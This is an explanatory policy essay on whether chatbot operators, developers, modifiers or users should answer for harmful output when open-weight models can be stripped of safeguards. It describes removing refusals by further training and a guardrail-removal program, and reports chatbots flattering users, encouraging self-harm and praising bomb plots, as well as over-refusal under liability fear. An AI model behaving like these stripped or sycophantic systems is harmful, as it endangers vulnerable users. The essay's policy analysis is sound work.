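# Should chatbot operators carry safety duties when users can run open-source models?

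## Content rules, open models and the people who could be held responsible

A chatbot is a program that answers requests in ordinary language, using a large model trained on text. Companies that offer chatbots to the public restrict what the chatbots may produce, for instance by forbidding help with fraud or weapons. Such a restriction, whether a company or a legislature sets it, is a content rule, and the technical measures that enforce it are guardrails. But since 2023, people have been able to download capable models, run them on their own machines and alter them so that they no longer refuse requests. When a chatbot's output helps someone do harm, several parties could be held responsible, and lawmakers, companies and researchers disagree about which.

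A man wants a fake message in which a woman's son says he is in trouble and needs money at once. If he asks a large hosted chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, which runs on a company's servers, the model will probably decline. If it doesn't, a filter may block the answer, and the company can connect the request to his account.

He could instead pay for a website that offers a stripped model, which somebody has altered so that it no longer refuses requests, and get his message there. The website's owner could read the message, block it and close his account, but the owner is selling a service without such interference.

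A user could instead download a model stripped of its safeguards and run it on his own laptop. He would get the message he wanted, and nobody else would learn that he had asked. Hardware is not a major obstacle. The smaller of the two models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) can run with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in August 2025 that one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models equal to the best from six to twelve months earlier.

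### Who can see the request, and who can stop it

The woman loses the same money in each case. What changes is who stood in a position to prevent it.

The developer trained the model and decided whether to publish its weights, the learned numbers the model uses to turn a request into an answer. A developer can monitor how the model is used if it keeps the weights private, but it cannot see what people do with published weights on their own machines. If it publishes them, its last good chance to prevent the message is before release.

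The operator offers the chatbot to the public. OpenAI and Anthropic are both developer and operator when people use ChatGPT or Claude, but many businesses build a chatbot on a model they rent. Anthropic advises these businesses to consider requiring an account and to suspend customers who repeatedly break its rules. It lets them decide whether to send it an identifier for each end user. The operator may therefore know who the man is when the developer has only the text of his messages.

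A modifier alters a published model and uses it or passes it on. Whoever removed the safeguards from the model on the man's laptop may have done so a year earlier and know nothing of him. He probably got the altered copy from a model repository, a site such as Hugging Face where anyone can download models. The repository can take a model down. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge in the *International AI Safety Report* that removal is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though a motivated person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere.

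Another party that could be held responsible is the inference provider, a company that runs models on its servers for paying customers. The website with the stripped model may well rent its computing from one. People can run open-weight models at home, but a great deal of their use passes through inference providers. In July 2026 the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of competing systems, were all open-weight models from Chinese companies, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Because requests and answers cross the provider's machines, it could in principle screen them, and it can also decline to serve a particular model.

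The user knows what the message is for and decides whether to send it. When he runs the model on a laptop, he is also the only party still involved. The developer, modifier and repository have already done their part, and there is no operator because nobody is offering the chatbot to the public.

### The layers of control on a hosted chatbot

A large hosted chatbot applies several layers of controls to the man's request. In a September 2026 account of preparing its Astra model for release, OpenAI listed refusals learned in training, system-wide classifiers, and later detection and disruption of abusers. Anthropic describes similar layers, including written policies, training, real-time enforcement and the search for new kinds of misuse.

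After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developer trains it further on demonstrations and on people's ratings of its answers. This adjusts the model's weights so that it tends to give the kinds of answers the raters preferred, including refusals of harmful requests. Because the tendency to refuse is part of the weights, anyone who copies the weights also copies that tendency.

The operator then adds written instructions, which its software places before each conversation. A bank might use them to limit its chatbot to questions about accounts. OpenAI trains its models to give priority to system-level instructions when instructions conflict, then to those of the business that built the application, then to the user's. A downloaded model still has this ranking, but a user who runs it on a laptop can write the instructions at every level.

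Filters are programs, separate from the model's weights, that inspect the request before it reaches the model and the answer before it reaches the user. They can catch what training missed, but they require extra computing.

Account monitoring means looking for patterns across many requests. Someone who asks for one letter from a son in trouble might be writing a short story, but that is almost certainly not the reason if they ask for three hundred with different names. Under its usage policy, Anthropic may warn a suspected violator, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate that person's access. Between July and December 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals from people whose accounts it had closed, and it reversed its decision in about 1,700 cases.

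Finally, the company can change the model or withdraw it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. It could not have done this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

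Someone who downloads an ordinary open-weight model gets its trained refusals but few other safeguards. In its model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI warns businesses that in some contexts they will need to add their own safeguards to match the protections around its hosted models. A developer can publish a filter with the weights, but Casper and colleagues point out that users can easily switch it off. Removing the refusals takes more effort, but Casper and colleagues say that enough further training will undo any model's safeguards. They note that people have already done this to thousands of text models.

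| Control | Large hosted chatbot | Stripped model sold online | Stripped model on a laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | Present | Gone | Gone |
| Standing instructions | The operator writes them | The operator writes them | The user writes them |
| Filters on requests and answers | The operator runs them | The operator or inference provider could run them | None, unless the user installs one |
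| Account monitoring and bans | The operator carries them out | The operator could carry them out | There is no account |
| Changing or withdrawing the model | The developer or operator can do it | The operator or inference provider can do it | Only the user can do it |

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the critical boundary at the point where weights become public. Before then, a developer can update its filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down, and afterwards it can do none of these. This is right about developers but less helpful about the paid website, which depends on published weights but is run by a company that could use nearly every control a large operator has. That company lacks the will to use them, and a legal obligation might supply it, but there is no such company to regulate when someone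 runs the model on their own laptop.

### Open-weight and open-source models

Downloadable models are usually called "open-source", often wrongly. Open-source software normally comes with a licence that lets others use and change it with few conditions. Most developers of downloadable models publish the weights but not the training data or training code. Some also attach restrictive licences, and Bengio and colleagues give Meta's Llama models as an example. They describe a range of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use, through chatbots and paid programming access, to models whose weights, data and code are all free to use without restriction. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that researchers and standards groups still disagree about how much of the training process a developer must disclose for a model to count as open-source.

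The weights matter most to the question of responsibility because they are all someone needs to run or alter a model. Data and code help outsiders learn what the model contains. A licence can forbid people from using the model for fraud, but it cannot prevent them from doing so.

Publishing weights also has benefits, which any duty on publication would put at some risk. Researchers can examine a model directly. People with little money can adapt one to a neglected language or to legal drafting. Running a model privately hides the man's fraud from everyone, but it also lets a clinic process its patients' records without sending them to another company's servers.

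### LLaMA and Alpaca

The problem took its present form in the spring of 2023. That February Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to approved researchers under a non-commercial licence. On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests for access, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. Meta asked the code-sharing site GitHub to remove one user's copy for infringing copyright, and that copy went offline, but others were already circulating.

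Ten days after the leak, a group at Stanford University turned LLaMA into something like a chatbot for less than $600. LLaMA could continue a text, but Meta had not trained it mainly to follow instructions. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, used a commercial OpenAI model to expand 175 human-written instructions and answers into 52,000 examples, for less than $500. They then trained the smallest LLaMA model on these examples for three hours on eight graphics processors, for less than $100. In a blind comparison, five of the students preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times. The test was small and the developers were the judges, but it is the source of the often repeated claim that a rival to a commercial chatbot cost $600.

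The $600 covered only the adaptation of an existing model. Meta's paper, *LLaMA* (2023), puts the training of that smallest version at 82,432 processor-hours, about 3,400 times the 24 that Alpaca needed on the same type of chip. At the price Taori and colleagues paid for computing, that would come to as much as $340,000. Developing the whole LLaMA family occupied 2,048 processors for about five months. The final training runs account for less than a third of the electricity Meta estimated for that period, so most of it presumably went on experiments and abandoned attempts. Alpaca also depended on OpenAI's investment, because an OpenAI model generated its training examples. A modifier can therefore work on a student's budget only if a developer has first spent far more and released the weights.

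LLaMA had few guardrails to remove, though people sometimes suppose that the $600 paid for removing them. Taori and colleagues wrote that they had not designed adequate safety measures. They put a filter and a watermark on their public demonstration but conceded that people could get round both once the weights were released. They later closed the demonstration, citing hosting costs and inadequate filters, but their data and training recipe were already public.

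In June 2023 the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive about the leak of its LLaMA model (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse*, 2023). In one of their examples, ChatGPT declined to write a note from a supposed son in need of money, but LLaMA wrote it. The senators granted that open models help research and competition, but thought centralised models were easier to update and control, at least at that stage. They asked what Meta had done to assess the risk before release and whether it had considered keeping the model on its own servers. They addressed these questions to Meta as the model's developer, although it had not written any fraudulent note and was not running the chatbot that might write one.

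### Duties, liability and rules about content

In law, "answering for" a harmful output can mean two things. A safety duty is an obligation to take precautions before harm occurs. If the law requires an operator to screen for fraud, an operator that runs no screening has breached that duty even if no customer ever defrauds anyone. Liability means having to pay or be punished after harm has occurred, as when the woman sues for her money or a prosecutor charges the man. The two often overlap, because neglecting a duty can make a company liable.

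Safety duties and liability suit different parties. A duty requires an authority that can find and check on whoever owes it, which is feasible for a few dozen companies but hardly for millions of laptop owners. Liability requires a harm and a defendant whom the victim or the state can identify. It suits a laptop user well enough if the police can find him, but it suits a distant developer badly. Casper and colleagues observe that open-weight models often go through many stages of modification and redistribution, in several countries, and that this makes accountability harder to determine. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear who should be held accountable when someone modifies such a model for harmful purposes.

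A rule about content also differs from a duty to take care. Under a rule that a chatbot must not produce fraudulent messages, one such message is a breach, however hard the operator tried to prevent it. A duty to take care concerns the operator's conduct, so an operator with sensible filters may have met it even if a fraudulent message got through, and an operator with no filters may have failed it without anything going wrong.

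The distinction matters most for developers that publish weights, because they can take care before release but cannot control what a model produces afterwards. Before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI imitated an attacker by training the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It concluded that this version stayed below its own threshold for high risk. It also reasoned that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because on most of the tests at least one existing open model came close to the dangerous version without being altered. An operator of a hosted chatbot could similarly argue that refusing to answer achieves little if the answer is already available elsewhere.

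### The question

Legal safety duties on the operators of hosted chatbots may lead to displacement, the movement of users from a restricted service to an unrestricted substitute, such as an open model with its safeguards removed. If everyone ChatGPT refused switched to such a model on their own laptop, a duty on ChatGPT's operator would burden honest users and protect nobody. If hardly anyone switched, the duty might prevent a good deal of harm even though a substitute was available.

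A legislature could still place the duty on operators, since they see the request and can stop it. It could instead hold the user responsible, as the person who wanted the message and sent it. A third option is to hold responsible those who make open models available as a substitute: the developers that publish weights, the modifiers who strip out safeguards, the repositories that host the results and the inference providers that run them. A legislature could also combine these options, and could give a duty to one party and liability to another.

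## The case for placing the duty on chatbot operators

Much of the recent argument for an operator's duty concerns children rather than fraudsters. Suppose a fifteen-year-old girl tells a companion chatbot, one that acts as a friend or partner, that she no longer wants to live. It keeps her talking for two hours and never suggests that she speak to anyone else. Unlike the man who wanted a fake message in order to hurt somebody, the girl is herself the person at risk, and she has not tried to get round any guardrail. Holding users responsible would therefore not help her.

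Supporters of operator duties say the operator is best placed to help. It chose the chatbot's personality and decided whether the chatbot would remember past conversations. Its software processes every message. It can quickly change the product for all its users, and it earns money from their subscriptions or attention. Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026) compares chatbots with chargers that start fires and airbags that fail to open, and says companies should be responsible for all three in the same way. More than 70 organisations have endorsed the bill.

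Operators also serve most users. Meta has objected that many companies help build an AI system, so the one that trained the model should not be responsible for everything it does. The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies* accepts this when a user has retrained a model on their own computer, but replies that nearly everyone uses AI in a browser or an app, from the company that made the model and controls it. This reply overlooks the many operators that rent a model from another company. In the magazine's own poll, 79% of respondents said companies should definitely or probably be liable when people come to harm by following a chatbot's advice, though the question did not cover precautions to prevent that harm.

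### The proposal of November 2026

In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), the policy analyst Allie Maloney calls on Congress to impose a duty of care on companies that develop or deploy chatbots. They would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harms to minors when designing and operating chatbots, evaluate their products' safety for minors, and publish the results. If a child were still harmed, the family would have a clearer way to sue.

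Maloney doesn't trust voluntary promises. Companies have kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023, and they have strong reasons to keep users talking. Leaked documents showed that Meta was training chatbots to message users first so that they would come back. In October 2026 Common Sense Media, a children's nonprofit, rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk", partly because it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. Maloney thinks a compulsory risk assessment would probably have caught this before release. That seems right, since outsiders found the fault by testing the finished product. However, tests miss failures that nobody thinks to look for.

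Maloney admits that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards even if the large companies keep their promises. This is a reason to prefer a law, which would also bind the less careful companies. A law would not help with a model that a teenager runs at home.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The theory behind the operator's duty comes largely from Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar and judge. Hackney (2014) explains in *Guido Calabresi and the Construction of Contemporary American Legal Theory* that Calabresi saw the main economic aim of accident law as reducing the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. If a precaution costs $10 per user and prevents only $8 of harm per user, society is better off without it. Calabresi treated justice as a constraint on this aim, so an efficient rule could still be unacceptable if it was unjust.

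Under the "cheapest cost avoider" principle, the law should usually put the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) fitted this principle into a framework covering both property and accident law. The cheapest cost avoider may not be the party at fault. The Federalist Society's *Best Cost Avoider* gives the example of a factory that pollutes a nearby household. If the cheapest solution is for the household to move, the household is the best cost avoider, even though it harmed nobody.

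Read literally, the test seems to place the duty on the fraudster rather than the operator, because the fraudster could avoid the harm at no expense by not sending the message. But he doesn't want to avoid it, and the law can deter him only with a penalty he expects to suffer.

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people, such as accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, liable for misconduct they did not commit but might have prevented. This liability usually supplements other enforcement, so a duty on ChatGPT's operator need not excuse the man. A gatekeeper is only useful, however, if the wrongdoer has to pass through the gate. A company that needs an independent audit cannot audit itself, but the man can write his own message or find another chatbot. The girl isn't trying to get around the operator, so it is a better gatekeeper for her than for him.

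A penalty may fail to deter the man even if the police can find him. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) points out that someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one, because they have no more to lose. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay in full "judgment proof". Such people take too little care and engage in risky activities too often.

The effect depends on the liability rule. Suppose an activity has a 10% chance of causing $100,000 of harm, and a $2,500 precaution would halve that chance. The precaution prevents $5,000 of expected harm, so it is worth taking. Under strict liability, people pay for any harm they cause, however careful they were. Someone with $30,000 would gain only $1,500 from the precaution (5% of $30,000) and would skip it. Under negligence, only careless people pay, so anyone who takes the precaution avoids liability. That is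 worth $3,000 to the same person (10% of $30,000), who would therefore take it. With these figures, people have reason to take the precaution under strict liability only if they have more than $50,000, but under negligence they need only more than $25,000. Shavell proves the general result that negligence secures proper care at lower levels of wealth.

Large operators have far more to lose than most of their users, which favours placing a duty on them. This argument is much weaker for small operators.

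The operator is not always the company that can fix a fault most cheaply. A bank that rents a model can rewrite the model's instructions but may be unable to retrain it. Sharkey's *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses a case in which the US Supreme Court held that a turbine manufacturer could be liable for asbestos in parts another firm had added, because the manufacturer would often be better placed to warn of the danger. By similar reasoning, a developer might owe a duty for a chatbot that someone else runs. The division between developer and operator matters less for the largest chatbots, which their developers run themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, defines a developer that deploys its own system as an operator too.

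### Reasonable care when guardrails leak

A duty of care, unlike a rule about content, requires operators to take only reasonable precautions. This is the main answer to the usual objection, which is that guardrails sometimes fail. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known economic test of what is reasonable in a 1947 case, which *Legal Theory* discusses. Under his test, a precaution is required if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the chance of that harm.

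A filter that stops 70 of every 100 dangerous conversations can easily pass this test, even though 30 get through. The case for the filter would be weaker if users moved the blocked conversations to models with their safeguards removed, because the filter would not have prevented harm in those cases.

A duty of care can also require much more than content rules. In *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) compared an Australian code, laws in New York and California, and OpenAI's own policies on companion chatbots. They identified three kinds of measures: "locks and blocks" that keep users away from certain content, measures against unhealthy attachment, and procedures that hold companies to account. They found that none of the regimes made full use of all three.

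MacKenzie reports in *ARI Calls for AI Evaluations on Kids Safety at CAISI, NIST* that current and proposed safeguards rely mainly on age checks and parental controls, and that few address the design of the underlying model. An age check would also not protect a nineteen-year-old in the same state as the girl.

Testing before release could reach both of them. The Future of Life Institute wants this testing to be independent of the company. A tester might pose as a distressed teenager in many long conversations and count how often the chatbot suggested help. The operator would then need a plan for real cases. California already requires protocols for responding to suicidal users, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *A UX Design Perspective on Improving AI Safety* suggests human crisis staff and a way to pass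 serious cases to them.

Other requirements would change what kind of companion the chatbot is. Maloney links many harms to memory of past conversations and to human-like personas, so an operator might limit what a companion remembers about a minor or stop it from professing love. The American Medical Association would forbid chatbots to present themselves as licensed clinicians. Users cannot get around a memory limit by rewording a request, because the chatbot cannot recall a conversation that the operator never stored.

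In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), the technology policy think tank ITIF warns that a feature that harms one child may be valuable to another. ITIF would rather give parents controls, such as time limits or a setting that reduces flattery. These controls suit attentive parents, but Maloney notes that teenagers often use the less guarded chatbots without their parents' knowledge.

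After release, the operator could monitor for new failures and report serious incidents. Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *Common Chatbot Provisions*, found several American measures whose transparency provisions would include public reports on safety protocols and incidents. Such reports would let a regulator notice when several companies' chatbots had failed in the same way.

Fraser and colleagues think even a full list would be too narrow. A company that controls somebody's closest companion has power over that person, and may use it in ways that no legislature has listed. They therefore want an open-ended duty of care. Their argument rests on legal texts and psychology, and they did not test whether any of these measures reduced harm. An open-ended duty also leaves companies unsure what will satisfy it. The Argument accepts that nobody yet agrees on what responsible release involves, but thinks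 companies would benefit from a reason to settle it.

### One conversation that gets through

Suppose the operator of the girl's chatbot took all these precautions, and its crisis filter catches 98 of every 100 messages like hers. She writes in slang the filter does not recognise, the chatbot answers as though she were joking, and she comes to harm.

If the law judges the operator's process, a court looks at the precautions the operator took beforehand. A careful operator probably met its duty, so the victim's family gets nothing. If the law judges the outcome, the careful operator must pay, just as one with no filter would. The family doesn't have to show which precaution was missing, and the operator benefits from its care only by having fewer such cases to pay for.

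A company can satisfy a process duty on paper by commissioning tests and filing reports, yet change very little. Courts also need experts to tell them what was reasonable. Ramakrishnan observes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that many of the leading independent testers used to work for the large AI companies and depend on them for access to models.

An outcome duty avoids that inquiry but sets a standard that no operator can meet. Fraser and colleagues estimate from OpenAI's figures that users have more than a million conversations with ChatGPT about suicide each week. A filter that caught 98 in 100 would miss over 20,000 a week. Most of those would presumably end without injury, but the operator could not prevent every injury.

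Ramakrishnan proposes a compromise. If a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, such as by encouraging a user to commit suicide, the victim's family should be able to reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The jury could find for the family but would not have to, and the company could use its test records in its defense. Courts already treat some product malfunctions this way. The proposal is about developers, but the largest companies both develop and operate their chatbots. Under it, the girl's family would not need to find an expert, and the jury could still count the filter in the operator's favor.

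Sharkey thinks liability brings hazards to light, as lawsuits over medicines have uncovered some that regulators did not know about. Ramakrishnan fears that it will lead companies to avoid investigating dangers and disclosing them. Both effects are plausible, and a legal duty to test and publish would reduce this avoidance because companies could no longer choose whether to do so. Both scholars want regulation before release as well as liability afterwards.

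### Conduct that would be unlawful in a person

Another way to set the standard is to compare the chatbot with a person. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*, argues that a company should be liable whenever its chatbot gives advice that would make a human adviser liable. The company could also use any free-speech defence available to the human adviser. Under this standard, a company whose chatbot practised medicine directly with patients would be liable for practising without a licence and for malpractice. MacCarthy doubts that disclaimers should protect the company, comparing them to a carmaker's announcement that its brakes sometimes fail and that drivers should not rely on them.

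Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that if a company is liable for its human writers and doctors but not for its chatbots, it has an incentive to replace the people with chatbots even when the chatbots make more mistakes.

Ramakrishnan would use the comparison to fill gaps in negligence law, which rarely covers purely financial loss or emotional distress. If a model defrauded a stranger to keep its user's business profitable, the stranger might have no claim against the developer, however careless the developer had been. A general duty to avoid causing distress would go too far, because a company might then be liable for withdrawing a model that users had grown attached to. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a duty to take care not to release systems that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. Unlike MacCarthy's rule, this duty would not make a company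 liable if it had taken proper care.

The comparison works well for bad medical advice. It is harder to apply to the man's fake message, because a human copywriter who thought it was for a play would have done nothing wrong, while one who knew its purpose might be an accomplice. A court would have to decide what the conversation had revealed about the man's purpose. The comparison may help the girl least, because a friend who listened for two hours and suggested nothing would generally have broken no law. The case for protecting her has to rest instead on the fact that the operator is a business that designed a product to hold her attention.

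### Refusals, surveillance and cost

Operators that fear lawsuits may make their chatbots refuse too many requests. The Argument favours liability but expresses doubt about applying it to medical advice, because chatbots have saved lives by telling people to go to the emergency room, and a company liable for all its chatbot's medical advice would try to stop the chatbot from giving any. The American Medical Association says a chatbot should not even suggest conditions such as anxiety or depression. A chatbot that followed this rule might leave out a remark that would have sent someone to a doctor.

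Supporters can reply that reasonable care includes considering the harm that refusals do. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability partly because negligence gives more weight to the benefits that a risky activity brings to others. And if the chatbot had ended the girl's conversation, its operator would hardly have taken care of her. But operators would still have more reason to worry about answers than refusals, because someone harmed by an answer has a transcript to take to court, while someone harmed by a refusal may never learn what they missed. A regulator could partly correct for this by counting needless refusals alongside dangerous answers in the same tests.

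A duty to notice danger also gives operators a reason to watch users more closely. Therapists have faced a similar problem since a California case in which a patient killed a woman after making threats that clinicians knew about. According to Lawfare, the state's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect identifiable people from a seriously dangerous patient, and many in the profession worried about how far this duty extended. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo sees promise in having private firms help regulators that have few resources, but warns that badly designed duties would give those firms power without accountability.

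False alarms make the surveillance problem worse. If 1.2 million of 800 million weekly conversations concerned suicide, a detector that caught all of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest would raise about eight million false alarms, nearly seven for each real case. A false alarm does little harm if the chatbot only shows a hotline number, but it may do a great deal if the operator sends a transcript to the police or a parent. The surveillance objection is therefore strong against a duty to report users and much weaker against a duty to respond within the conversation, particularly if the law also limits what data the operator may keep. The Future of Life Institute's bill combines its duty of care with data protection.

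Compliance costs also fall unevenly. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* argues that an occasional lawsuit is a nuisance to OpenAI, which it values at $500 billion, but could ruin a small team. Its main concern is developers of open models, however, and it agrees that companies deploying chatbots should be held responsible for the harm they cause.

Nonnecke (2026), in *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care*, replies for Americans for Responsible Innovation that the standard is reasonableness, so courts are unlikely to expect as much of a start-up as of a giant. But if courts do expect less of small operators, children will get less protection on some of the chatbots Maloney fears they will drift to. Nonnecke also notes that the car and toy industries grew large under safety regulation. Their growth shows that an industry can survive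 such rules, but not that its small firms can.

Some operators will be unable to pay damages at all. Character.AI, a companion chatbot company facing claims over teenagers' suicides, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. The problem Shavell described is a good reason to prefer duties that a regulator can enforce before anyone is hurt. An order to test a chatbot or take it offline can be effective against a company that could never pay a large judgment.

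A legislature could also require operators to hold minimum assets or carry liability insurance, two remedies that Shavell (2005) examines. The requirement would matter because a company with $30,000 has little reason to insure itself voluntarily against a $100,000 claim, when 70% of the premium would cover losses it would never otherwise bear. Insurance improves safety only if the insurer can check the company's precautions and set its price accordingly; otherwise the insured company has less reason to be careful. Insurers could use published test results to check those precautions. The owner of a website selling a model stripped of its safeguards would probably never apply for a policy, and a regulator would have to find the site and shut it down.

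## The case for holding users responsible

If a regulator shut down the website that sells a stripped model, the man could still download a similar one and write his fake message on a laptop. Some opponents of operator duties conclude that the law should focus on him. They argue that the duties do not work and that he should be held responsible for the fraud because he chose to commit it. The second argument would hold even if the duties worked perfectly.

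### The futility argument

The claim that operator duties do not work can be set out in four steps:

1. Users can get round the content rules on hosted chatbots.
2. A free model without those rules is within easy reach.
3. People who mean harm will switch to such a model if a hosted chatbot refuses them.
4. Therefore, safety duties on operators prevent little harm and burden everyone else.

The three premises are empirical, and each is a matter of degree. Suppose 100 fraudsters ask a hosted chatbot for help. Twenty get round its guardrails, and 60 of the other 80 switch to a model stripped of its guardrails that serves them just as well. The chatbot's guardrails have then prevented 20 frauds. They would prevent none only if all 100 fraudsters got round them or everyone they stopped switched to an equally good substitute. The thousands of stripped models online show that substitutes are available,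 but not how many fraudsters switch to one.

The conclusion also covers only people who mean harm. A duty that did nothing to prevent fraud might still protect the girl with the companion chatbot. The burden on other users also depends on the duty, since showing a hotline number burdens them much less than checking everybody's identity.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, gave an early version of the argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was writing four months after the LLaMA leak, against proposals to license the development of powerful models. He called attempts to control the use of AI "pointless and ineffective", because anyone can copy a model's weights and volunteers with gaming computers could train a large model together over the internet. Capable open models did arrive, but mainly because well-funded companies chose to publish them. That weakens his case,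 since regulating a company's decision to publish is easier than regulating thousands of volunteers.

Even if all three premises were true, it would not follow that users should answer for the harm. A legislature might hold nobody responsible, or it might hold the companies that publish open models responsible. The argument also needs a moral premise, such as that people should answer for harm they choose to cause. Anyone who accepts that premise has a reason to hold the man responsible, whether or not he could have used another model.

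An operator that knowingly helps is also not excused because refusing would have been futile. If an employee read the man's request, understood it and let the chatbot answer because he was a paying customer, the operator would have taken part in a fraud, even if the man could have got the message elsewhere.

### The chatbot as a tool

In May 2026 NPR interviewed the developer of a program that removes guardrails from open-weight models. In the interview, carried in WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), he compares an AI model to a search engine and calls criminal use "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools". He objects that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and finds the result intellectually stifling. He also fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will stay powerful forever.

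Howard applies the same idea to the law. He writes that when someone does harm with a general-purpose tool that somebody else made, the toolmaker doesn't get in trouble. Willison (2024) quotes a later passage in which Howard warns that if toolmakers were liable for misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could make such tools.

"General-purpose" describes a language model better than it describes a program whose only function is to remove a model's refusals. But the resulting models have legitimate uses. People interviewed by NPR mentioned cybersecurity research and law enforcement simulations of terrorist attacks.

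The comparison with tools is most convincing for a model that runs on a user's laptop, because its developer, like a toolmaker, cannot see what people do with it. The operator of a hosted chatbot produces each answer on request, so it is more like a workshop that cuts keys to order than a shop that sells tools.

Unlike an ordinary tool, a model can also encourage its user. Samuel Hunter, who studies terrorism at a research consortium in Nebraska, told NPR that some models stripped of their safeguards respond to a bomb plot with cheerful praise. He found this more worrying than the information they supply, particularly for someone with no other social connection.

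In early 2023, the psychologist Gary Marcus warned that Microsoft's Bing chatbot could produce misinformation once somebody had broken its filters. Mike Solana of the investment firm Founders Fund mocked the complaint. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, took Solana to mean that the user was at fault, as someone who typed the falsehoods in a text editor would be. It replied that a text editor cannot write persuasive misinformation in bulk, and that drivers, unlike chatbot users, get a manual and rules about proper use. Companies have since published usage policies and descriptions of their models, so users know more about what they are not supposed to do, but they still can't predict what a chatbot will answer.

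### Adults and access to information

The case for user responsibility also draws on adults' freedom to learn and decide for themselves. John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), discussed a similar problem in the sale of poisons. Mill thought the state could rightly ban poison if people used it only for murder, but people also buy it for useful purposes, and a ban would stop them too. He accepted warning labels, since any buyer would want to know that the product was poisonous. He rejected requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because this would always be expensive and would sometimes make honest purchases impossible. He also thought governments were more likely to abuse prevention than punishment, since almost any freedom makes some crime easier.

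MIT OpenCourseWare's *Scanlon's "A Theory of Freedom of Expression"* describes a related theory that the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed in 1972. Under his "Millian Principle", the state may not restrict expression on the grounds that it could give people false beliefs or persuade them that a harmful act is worth doing. People who regard themselves as autonomous could not accept a government that decided which reasons they could hear. Because the theory rests mainly on the listener's freedom, it could protect someone who reads a chatbot's answer even if the chatbot has no right to speak.

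However, Scanlon's theory protects much less than the guardrail remover wants. Scanlon allowed the state to restrict expression that supplies the means to do harm, such as instructions for making nerve gas. The man's fake message is also a means, whereas an essay defending an extreme ideology offers reasons. Some speech seems to do both, such as telling a robber that a certain bank has lax security. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* describes the theory as a limit on what laws the state may make, so it applies to a law requiring a chatbot to refuse, but not to a company's decision to make its own chatbot refuse.

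### Regulating use and not development

In American politics, supporters of this view usually say that the law should regulate how people use AI, not how companies develop it. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, compares AI to a hammer. If someone hurts a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker, and legislators do not write special rules for making hammers. Laws against fraud already apply to people who use AI, so Perault would fund enforcement, for instance by training prosecutors. He argues that rules on development would fall hardest on start-ups, which cannot assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance.

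Perault works for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in technology start-ups and stands to gain if they have fewer duties. That is a reason to want independent evidence about the burden, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. In a January 2026 podcast episode, *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, the firm repeated its position that policymakers should concentrate on harmful uses until people better understand the risks that AI adds to those of existing technology.

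"Use" in this debate includes what companies do with a model, not only what the person at the keyboard does. Howard defines it as making a model part of a system, and Perault approves of laws that apply to the websites and programs people deal with directly. A company that offers a companion chatbot to teenagers is using a model in this sense, so a law on how the company treats those teenagers would regulate use. The argument is therefore a much stronger defense of developers that publish models than of operators.

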